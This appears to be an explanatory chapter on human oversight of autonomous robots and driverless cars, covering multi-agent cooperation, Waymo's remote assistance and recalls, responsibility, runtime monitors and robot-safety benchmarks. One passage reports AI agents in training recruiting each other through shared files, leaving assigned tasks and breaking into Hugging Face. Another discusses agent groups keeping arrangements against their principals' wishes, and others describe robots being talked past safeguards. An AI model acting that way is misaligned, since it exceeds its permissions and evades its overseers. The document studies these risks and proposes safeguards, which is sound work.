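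| Choice | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the fast aisle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot 1 fast, robot 2 slow | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Robot 1 slow, robot 2 fast | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Both take the slow aisle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the two robots does better in the fast aisle whatever the other does, so both go there and get 3. They would average 4 if they split up. Each robot has served its own principal faithfully, but the principals jointly get less than they could have.

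Sourbut and colleagues separate four things that can go wrong, and give each a measure that is 1 at its best:

- Individual alignment compares a robot's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 − *d*/2, where *d* is the distance between their utility functions after rescaling. Opposite preferences give 0.
- Individual capability is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of the attainable benefit that the robot misses, given what the others do.
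- Collective alignment is 1 minus the average distance between each robot's utility and the welfare of the whole group, with more weight on robots that have stronger preferences.
- Collective capability, *CC*, measures how well the robots overcome their conflicting incentives. They must achieve an average welfare of at least *w*ε + *CC* × (*w*∗ − *w*₀).

In the last formula, *w*∗ is the best average the robots could reach. *w*₀ is the worst they could get if each made its best selfish choice, and *w*ε is the worst if they also made mistakes of size ε. The two robots in the aisles make no mistakes, so *w*₀ and *w*ε are both 3, and *w*∗ is 4. *CC* is 0 if they crowd into the fast aisle and 1 if they split up. With the scaling from Sourbut and colleagues' experiments, the robots' collective alignment is about 0.35.

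The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. When every robot shares its principal's utility function exactly, the limit is:

loss ≤ (*w*₀ − *w*ε) + (1 − *CC*) × (*w*∗ − *w*₀)

The first part is the loss from individual mistakes and the second is the loss from failing to cooperate. For the two robots, the total is 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which equals their actual loss. The full formula adds a term for misaligned robots and another for robots that measure their principals' interests on different scales. If one maker scored every benefit ten times as high as another, robots that maximized the total score would always give the first maker's robot the fast aisle.

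Sourbut and colleagues also prove that the principals can lose almost everything at stake even if each robot is fully aligned and capable. In their simulations of small random games, the principals did better as each of the four measures rose, and alignment mattered more than capability.

Amazon largely avoids the cooperation problem by owning the whole fleet and having one coordinator assign jobs. The control problem then lies in the coordinator, which misdirects every robot at once if it is badly specified. Cooperation would become harder if robots from several companies shared a floor, or if each robot chose its own goals. The model only partly covers these situations, because each principal in it has exactly one agent, and the robot in aisle 12 already has at least three principals.

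The outcomes described so far are unwanted, but they are not new goals. Sunehag (2026) argues in *From Grind to Grasp* that coordination can also produce shared goals that nobody assigned, including the goal of keeping the group going. Settled roles can reduce the effort of working together. In one of Sunehag's examples, two programs each hold one piece of information. Combining and reporting it takes 18 operations when neither program has a role, and 13 when one always sends and the other always reports. Finding the roles can take a lot of work. If each of 20 robots suits only one of 20 jobs, and only trials can show which, finding the right match may take up to 190 trials. A group that takes this effort into account has a reason to keep its arrangements, even after the people it works for would prefer others.

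In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's software agents used shared files as message boards during training and security tests. Agents with separate tasks followed the notes they found there, left their own work and joined unauthorized projects, which led to break-ins at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Warehouse robots have no comparable way to recruit each other when a coordinator supplies every goal, but they might if they chose their own jobs and exchanged requests. One robot could ask a second to keep a bay clear, and the second could ask a third to take over its deliveries, leaving all three working on something no manager had requested.

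Sunehag, of Google DeepMind, proposes that robots and other devices coordinate only within arrangements their users have approved. The robots and devices would refer any change in their roles or commitments to those users. The same would apply to a request from a person the robot had not been assigned to follow. A cleaner's shout of "stop" should be an exception, because it would halt the robot without redirecting its work.

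The proposal could limit how many robots one supervisor can handle, and the fan-out formula can estimate that limit. If each robot referred a change every 10 minutes and the supervisor needed two minutes to consider it, she could handle at most six robots instead of 16. If she approved each request in 15 seconds, she could handle 41, but she would hardly be judging the requests. Sunehag allows agents to work without step-by-step approval inside an agreed mandate, so the supervisor's workload depends largely on how broadly people define that mandate. For example, the manager might let robots swap turns at the charger freely but require them to ask before one takes over another's aisle.

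## Oversight of driverless vehicles

A driverless car's software has to keep making decisions while it waits for human help, because a stopped car may block a lane or an ambulance. A warehouse robot, by contrast, can usually stand still while a supervisor considers its request. The car also has more discretion than a robot that needs permission to change aisles, since the passenger enters a destination and leaves almost everything else to software she has never tested.

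### What the passenger leaves open

The automated driving system, the software that drives the car, determines the route, lane and speed. It also determines how large a gap the car needs before turning across traffic, how firmly the car edges into a busy junction, and when to abandon the trip and stop.

A common design generates several possible paths for the next few seconds, predicts how other road users will move, and picks the path with the lowest total cost. Designers set some of the costs by hand, and a learning algorithm derives others from recordings of human drivers or from trials in simulation. Suppose a car is waiting to turn, and each second of waiting costs 1. The next gap in the traffic carries a crash risk of 0.0005. A safer gap, with a risk of 0.0001, will come 8 seconds later. If *C* is the cost of a crash:

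cost of turning now = 0.0005*C*

cost of waiting = 8 + 0.0001*C*

The car waits only if *C* is above 20,000. Neither the passenger nor oncoming drivers can influence that threshold.

Most of this is executive autonomy, because the turn is a means to the passenger's destination. Legislators and designers set other goals, such as stopping for a school bus, much as a vacuum cleaner's designer decides that it must keep its battery charged. Even when the software abandons a trip and pulls over, it switches to a goal the company gave it. The software doesn't invent goals, but its penalties and predictions can combine into a ranking that nobody chose.

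In autumn 2025, cars operated by Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, stopped for school buses but moved off again while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes the fault. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While yielding to a bus, the software sometimes classified the car as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

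That feature was not new. The trouble began with a release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo has not published the penalties its software assigns to different actions, but invented numbers show how a better or worse prediction can cause such a change in behavior. Suppose passing the bus carries a penalty of 5 and obstructing it a penalty of 8. If the software estimates a 0.3 probability that the car is obstructing the bus, the expected penalty for staying is 2.4, so the car stays. If a new release raises the estimate to 0.7, the expected penalty for staying rises to 5.6 and the car drives past the children, although nobody has changed the penalties.

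Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The software had wrongly put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus, and the update corrected this.

### Whom the car serves

The passenger, the operator and the manufacturer are all principals. Waymo fills most of the operator and manufacturer roles, because it owns the cars, develops the driving system and runs the service. This removes some of the conflicts that arise when several principals share an agent, but the passenger still has little power. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger whose robotaxi drove through a construction zone in May 2026 with police in pursuit. He said that the car sped up. Slade had chosen the destination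 but had no influence over how the car drove there.

Other road users are bystanders, and regulators act for them. Regulators can bind the operator, but other public bodies may only be able to make requests. Austin's school district had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars failing to stop for its buses. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked the company to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. This would have protected pupils but inconvenienced commuters. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus at about 7:55 a.m., during the hours the district had asked the company to avoid.

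### Remote assistance

The January car had stopped correctly and then sent a question to a person in Michigan. All the large American operators employ people to answer such questions. The companies described this work in letters to a US senator in February and March 2026 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

When Waymo's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available human agent with the right certification, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) shows that the agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. Simple tasks include checking whether anyone is still in the car, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. Answers take seconds on average, and the software keeps driving in the meantime. Waymo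 wrote that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

The software may also decline the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggests a path, but the car waits before taking it because a cyclist is about to cross.

| Company | What the remote worker may do | What has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | The car's software |
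| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | The truck's software |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | The car's software |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | The car's software |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive slowly as a last resort | The worker, within limits the software enforces |

Tesla's last resort is remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes over a video link. Its workers can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stranded car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

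The distinction between controlling a car remotely and advising it matters most for delay. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. A car at 35 mph travels about 2.3 metres in the first interval and 3.9 in the second, which could be fatal if someone were braking it remotely. The delay matters much less for advice, because the remote agent needs several seconds to think anyway.

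Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that remote assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not full teleoperators. The January incident supports this view. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

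*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites this as a reason to doubt the companies' claim that their cars reject dangerous advice. The doubt is fair, but it applies more to some kinds of advice than others. The software can check a suggested path against its own sensors, but if it sends a question because it can't classify what it sees, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. In terms of the off-switch game, the software gains from deferring only when the agent is less likely to be wrong than the software is. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that releases a car from a stop. If each agent erred independently once in 100 answers, both would be wrong once in 10,000, though two people looking at the same unclear picture will often make the same mistake.

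The senator's report also raises the possibility that a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence explains the error. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain it. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but the immediate failure was in oversight, by a person whose job was to judge the scene correctly.

### How many people, and how often

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether this is enough depends on how often the cars need help, which all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 140 a minute, or one per car about every 21 minutes.

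On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. Many cars sent requests at once, which caused delays, and cars standing at junctions added to the congestion. With the staffing just described, if 1,000 cars each sent one request in the same minute, the last would wait about seven minutes.

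The main problem was oversight rather than perception, since the cars could recognize a dark traffic signal. Waymo had made a routine decision depend on people who could not answer every car at once. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about outages so that they could act more decisively. This shortens the queue of requests by removing some human checks.

Requests for help also come mainly from the car's software, so a human agent who waits for them can't help if the software hasn't detected a problem. When a Waymo car tried to get round police vehicles holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway in November 2026, the officers blocked it with their cars. The highway patrol did not communicate with the company about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

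### Wrong stops and missed stops

The robotaxi company Cruise never recovered from a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, struck her and stopped. The car should have stayed still, but its software misjudged where she was and classified the crash as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as it did after most minor crashes, and dragged her about 20 feet.

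The car's perception system failed first, and then a rule that usually makes a stopped car safer made the injury worse. Public oversight suffered too. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, in part because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging when it first described the crash. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

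In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked, struck the child and stopped in its lane almost at once. A human agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb, so a person took part in the decision to move the car, which Cruise's software had made alone. The child reported minor injuries. Investigators have not said what, if anything, failed. They may have to consider whether 17 mph was too fast beside a school, which depends on the system's priorities.

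An empty Waymo car clearly got its priorities wrong on a flooded road on 20 April 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that the car, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The company had no software remedy ready, so on the same day it used a blunter control, changing its fleet's maps and weather rules to keep cars away from places where fast roads might flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

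Construction zones proved harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs in April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not detect that it was entering a construction zone. The "and/or" leaves it unclear whether perception or priorities failed in each case. This matters for the repair because better cone detection will not help a car that detects the cones but gives something else higher priority. The June update addressed both problems, and Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

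The update did not prevent further incidents. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the next came on 5 November, when three cars entered a construction zone. The car that tried to pass the police did so a day later. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways until the company showed that it had corrected the faults, and Waymo then suspended freeway service elsewhere too. The DMV was able to restrict the cars, but its oversight had depended on a repair that did not work.

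On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns hand signals and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company finished the hand-signal update on 6 November.

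NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November into whether Waymo's school-bus remedy worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had installed it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

Waymo calculates that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that its crash rate per million miles was falling. A low average crash rate doesn't show whether people can correct the fleet's mistakes. Unlike human drivers, Waymo cars share software, so if one misreads a row of cones, every car with the same software may repeat the mistake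 until the company finds a remedy that works.

### Meaningful human control

Nobody at Waymo steers a car, and the agents see only the situations that the software refers to them. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that people can still have control in the sense that matters morally. They wrote partly in response to a debate about autonomous weapons, and they set two conditions:

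- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

The conditions apply to the whole system of machines, people and organisations, so they cover the Austin car and the agent in Michigan together. The relevant reason for stopping was that children might cross the road. The car's first response tracked that reason. The agent presumably shared the reason but got the fact wrong by answering "No", so the system as a whole failed the tracking condition, even though the software had done better than most of the human drivers around it.

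The tracing condition is harder to assess. Waymo logs every exchange, so it can identify the agent, but the condition also requires understanding. The agent saw a narrow question about signals and may not have known how much the car's behavior would depend on the answer. The procedure's designers knew that a single answer could send a stopped car past a school bus. If one of them also knew how often agents make mistakes and accepted responsibility for the risk, the condition is met. It is not met if the engineers understood the software but nobody had considered the agents' errors, even if many people reviewed the design.

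The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count when they conflict. Slade wanted to get out of a construction zone alive, the workers wanted no cars in it, and other drivers wanted a clear lane. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness*, arrange reasons on a scale from a driver's immediate intention to a society's general norms, but this doesn't settle which should prevail. A system can also satisfy both conditions when nobody can stop it at the critical moment. Sterz and colleagues' requirement of causal power, described earlier, is stricter in this respect.

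### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be no one to hold responsible for what a learning machine does. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they know enough about how it behaves and can control it. When a machine learns from experience, its behaviour comes to depend on things its makers neither wrote nor foresaw, and its operator can't predict it either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes no one can justly be blamed for what they do.

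The school-bus recall shows the extent of this responsibility gap. Nobody at Waymo seems to have intended or foreseen that a change to a prediction method would send cars past buses. The first known event was on 22 September 2025. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company could act from then on, yet the update did not begin until 5 November. The gap is therefore widest at the first occurrence and narrows afterwards. The company was also responsible earlier for how it tested the release, since one can foresee that a change will have some unwelcome effect without knowing which.

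Sven Nyholm replied to Matthias in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that people and automated cars act together, with people in charge. People are responsible for what the car does because they set its purpose, supervise it and can update it. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), points out that holding someone responsible includes demanding an explanation or a repair as well as assigning blame. Waymo can owe an explanation or a repair even when no engineer was careless. These replies work well for companies, but they are less comforting to an injured person who wants to know which human did wrong, since it may be that nobody did.

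The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite error, blaming a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention, but also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly and supervised its drivers badly. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

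Remote agents could end up in the same position. Waymo told the senator that it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. This is a sensible way to correct individual errors. But the Michigan agent would become a moral crumple zone if the company treated the agent's "No" as the whole explanation and kept a procedure in which one wrong word can release a car. Elish's argument doesn't excuse every operator. The Uber driver, for example, wasn't doing the job. It is difficult to assign people a share of blame that matches what they could see and change.

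### Who answers in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility in advance. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if a company, the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how it drives. The Act protects the user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who may have to take over, from prosecution for driving offences, such as speeding, that occur while the system is driving. If the vehicle carries only passengers, a licensed operator oversees the journey. Companies and their senior managers can be prosecuted for giving false safety information or withholding safety information, which would cover a concealment like the one California alleged against Cruise. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim against whoever was at fault.

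The user-in-charge loses this protection and becomes responsible again a set time after the vehicle signals her to take over. If that time is too short for someone who has been reading, she may take the blame for a situation she has barely had time to understand, which is the kind of problem Elish describes. Most of the scheme has yet to take effect. In June 2025 the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

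United Nations rules govern which vehicles countries may approve, and mostly leave national law to determine who is to blame when something goes wrong. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane, and since 2023 has allowed them at up to 130 km/h. An amendment to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, in force since July 2022, lets an automated system satisfy the treaty's requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver, if the system complies with national law. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation covering automated driving more generally, with a vote planned for June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a documented argument that their driving system is safe, run a safety management system and report on how their vehicles perform in service.

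The United States has no equivalent of the British Act. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can demand crash reports and recalls. Senator Edward J. Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. In March 2026 his office announced that he would introduce a bill to set rules on where remote agents work, how qualified they are and how much delay is acceptable.

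States decide who counts as the driver, and their courts handle most claims for damages. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law, so a passenger in Austin isn't ticketed if the car illegally passes a school bus. California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that, according to Freedom Bunker, let police cite companies for their cars' violations and let the DMV restrict part of a fleet's operations. The DMV's November order still let Waymo's cars run on ordinary streets.

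American regulators therefore usually act after a service has begun. When Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin, NHTSA opened an investigation the next day.

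## Safety of deployed robots that keep learning

A driverless car's software usually changes only when its maker issues an update, but a warehouse robot that practises overnight can behave differently the next morning. Neither its maker nor a regulator will have tested the new behaviour, and how much that matters depends on what harm the robot could do.

Some hazards don't depend on the robot's goal. An arm that hits a cleaner's shoulder at a given speed and force causes the same injury whether the robot was delivering phone chargers or practising with envelopes. Other hazards come from what the robot is trying to do. It can carry a hot pan past a child, or park across a fire exit, without exceeding any limit on speed, force or distance. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the arm makes the same movement whether the boiling water lands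 in a mug or on a child's hand.

### Keeping a safe distance

Conventional machine safety deals well with speed, force and distance. One method, speed and separation monitoring, lets people and a robot share a floor as long as the robot can always stop before anyone reaches it. A scanner measures the gap to the nearest person, and a safety program applies the brakes when the gap shrinks to the protective distance:

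distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margin

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop. It moves at 1.0 m/s until the brakes engage, then covers 0.2 metres while braking. A margin of 0.1 metres allows for measurement error.

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2 metres

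A slower robot can work closer to people. At 0.5 m/s with the same brakes, it would take 0.2 seconds and 0.05 metres to stop, and the protective distance would be about 0.7 metres.

The formula does not include the robot's goal, so the distance stays at 1.2 metres whether the policy learns to reach for envelopes, bottles or cables. This holds provided that a separate safety program, which learning cannot alter, enforces the speed limit and applies the brakes.

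The calculation also assumes that the scanner detects everyone, that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, and that the brakes work as well as they did in tests. For someone running at 3 m/s, the required distance would be 1.9 metres. If a heavy load doubled the stopping time and braking distance, the required distance would be about 2 metres even for someone walking.

Learning can make some of these assumptions false. A robot that learns to carry two totes at once may take longer to stop than any robot the maker tested, and one that picks up a broom can reach further than its arm. The designer therefore has to calculate the safe distance for the heaviest and longest load the robot could pick up, or prevent it from picking up anything heavier or longer than the calculation assumes.

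Where contact is part of the job, engineers can instead limit the robot's power and force so that a collision is unlikely to injure anyone. The International Organization for Standardization's industrial-robot standard (ISO, 2025) covers both methods.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Braking when someone comes close is a basic form of runtime assurance, in which software checks a machine as it works and takes over before the machine breaks a safety limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime assurance as a practical complement to testing, because engineers still cannot completely verify realistic systems with learned components.

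The best-known design is Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the machine but is not guaranteed to be safe. A second, much simpler controller can keep the machine out of danger. A monitor switches control between the two. Engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers and for updating controllers on running machines, so it suits a robot whose policy changes after deployment.

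Suppose the robot from aisle 12 works beside the open edge of a loading dock, with its speed capped at 1.0 m/s. It needs 0.2 metres to brake, and the monitor checks its position ten times a second. The robot can travel 0.1 metres between checks, so the monitor must hand over to the braking program once the robot is within 0.3 metres of the edge. If the threshold were 0.25 metres, a robot just outside it at one check could be about 0.15 metres from the edge at the next, too close to stop. With the 0.3-metre threshold, the robot will not drive over the edge whatever its learned policy commands.

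*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the guarantee in terms of recoverable states. If the simple controller takes over while the machine is in one of these states, the machine stays within its safety limits from then on. But this holds only if the simple controller and the monitor both run correctly in every control cycle. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so a computer crash that disabled both controllers and the monitor would leave the robot unprotected unless its brakes closed by themselves.

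Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the simple backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. Roughly, the monitor lets the machine proceed only while the backup has a plan that passes a safety check. Otherwise, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally giving unsafe commands. The method still depends on the safety check and on how well the check's model predicts the machine's movements.

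Every version also depends on what the robot can detect. If a vision network fails to recognise the edge of the dock, a monitor that relies on the same network will miss it too, and so would a second copy of the network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends Simplex from control to perception, describes such shared faults as common in learned components. It recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor, which for this robot might mean using a laser scanner as well as the camera.

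A machine that isn't safe when it stops, such as a humanoid in mid-stride, may have no simple controller to fall back on. The monitor also enforces only the limits someone has specified. For example, a robot that brakes before the edge of the dock could block a nearby fire exit without breaking any of those limits.

### Testing a robot's common sense

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints too numerous to list in full. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, or point a knife at a person. The paper's ASIMOV benchmark, from Google DeepMind, tests whether a foundation model can recognise such cases.

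Staging these scenes with real people would be dangerous, so the researchers took ordinary pictures of homes and offices and had a model propose a hazardous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table. An image generator made the change, and the first model wrote instructions that might be desirable or undesirable in the new scene. Whether an instruction is desirable often depends on the context. For example, using the chainsaw to cut off a table leg suits a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the dishes. Other questions came from hospital injury reports.

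The evaluation set contains 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. The main score is how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. The best score, 84.3 per cent, came from a model whose prompt included a constitution like AutoRT's. People wrote AutoRT's rules by hand, but Sermanet and colleagues had a model derive rules from the hazardous scenes. An automatic process then amended the rules to make them more nuanced, which raised one constitution's score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

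The generated constitutions did better than hand-written ones and no constitution at all. A short constitution relies more on the model's own judgement, while a long, prescriptive one held up better when the model was compromised. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend a single constitution for all robots, since laws and customs differ.

An agreement rate of 84.3 per cent would not be enough for a safety device. Suppose a robot considers 1,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and the model is equally accurate on safe and dangerous actions. The model would let through one or two dangerous actions a day and block about 155 harmless ones. A robot in service would also have to detect the hazard itself, whereas the benchmark describes or shows each scene to the model.

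ASIMOV-2.0, the second version, partly addresses this by adding video. According to *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), its injury scenarios come from 2023 records in a system covering about 100 American hospitals. ASIMOV-2.0 also tests whether a model respects a particular robot's limits, such as an instruction not to lift more than 20 kilograms.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, identifies three weaknesses in the models from the results. The models understood danger better in text than in video. None reasoned adequately about the physical limits of a specific robot. The smaller models that can run on a robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud, which is a problem when the robot has to react before a cloud model can reply.

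Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether language models would discriminate between people or accept harmful instructions when directing robots. The discrimination tests covered how close a robot should stand to someone, which facial expression it should show, whom it should rescue and whom it should help at home. The models discriminated between groups of people and accepted some dangerous or unlawful instructions, such as taking away a person's mobility aid.

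Hundt and colleagues also cite earlier work in which robot software identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of other people. If a robot used such software to keep its distance, the protective distance would depend on a learned judgement after all, and some people would get less protection than others. The models in these tests are now old, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

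*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, concludes that robots in specialised workplaces need knowledge of the particular setting as well as general common sense. A robot with a general rule against blocking fire exits may still block one if it has no record that the warehouse uses the plain grey door behind bay 9 as a fire exit.

The survey also grades the consequences of a robot's actions separately from whether its independent safety mechanisms worked. A robot that swings a hot pan towards a child and is stopped by a safety scanner would get the second-worst grade, although nobody was hurt. Without this separation, a good scanner could hide the fact that the planner keeps choosing dangerous actions.

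*ARC* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, added another test called ASIMOV-Agentic. The paper describes such tests as necessary but insufficient, because they evaluate a model under test conditions and do not certify the whole robot or specify what it may do at a particular site.

Barez reports that people can talk AI-controlled robots into hazardous actions despite the safeguards in their models. He therefore recommends safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Google DeepMind also uses several layers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about whether an action is safe, and lower-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions.

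Designers can turn some goal-dependent hazards into simple limits. A fire exit stays in one place, so an engineer can mark the floor in front of it as a zone the robot must not stop in, and a monitor can enforce this without having to recognize exits. A temperature sensor in the gripper could prevent the robot from lifting anything hot. These limits make the robot less useful, since a kitchen robot that can't lift hot pans can't do much cooking. For hazards that depend on who is nearby and what they are doing, the robot still needs judgement.

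### Approval before sale

The usual way to approve a machine is to assess its risks, test it and then allow its sale. This works for a machine that changes only through wear, but it works poorly for one that keeps learning.

If a maker runs its robots for 10,000 hours without an injury, it can be 95 per cent confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the true rate is below 3 injuries per 10,000 hours in similar conditions. But this result applies only to the policy that was tested. If the policy changes after deployment, the maker needs a reason to believe that the change doesn't affect safety. The problem is greater when the robot also generates its own goals, because these may depend on the objects people leave in a building the maker has never seen, so the maker can't test them in advance.

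### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, addresses this directly. It refers to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. It covers warehouse robots but not road vehicles, which have their own rules, or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. These are the requirements that matter most for a robot that keeps learning:

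| Subject | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Include the hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution |
| Scope of action | Keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space" |
| Learning | Prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase |
| Correction | Make it possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe |
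| Records of decisions | Enable recording of how safety software reaches its decisions, with the data kept for one year |
| Records of software | Enable a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload |

A mobile robot that works autonomously must also operate in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles around it, or both, depending on the risks. Where relevant, it needs a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor an accurate view of the robot and alerts her to danger. She may use the function only to stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only when she can see the robot's working area, directly or by camera. If the function is off, the robot must not operate. The warehouse therefore couldn't switch the function off while the robot practices overnight, although the regulation doesn't require anyone to watch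 continuously.

The phrase "defined task" is hard to apply to a robot that chooses its own goals. If the maker defines the task as moving totes between listed shelves, the definition excludes practice with envelopes. A broader definition, such as keeping an aisle productive, covers almost anything the robot does, so the requirement restricts very little. A list of permitted objects, places and actions would be easier for an inspector to check.

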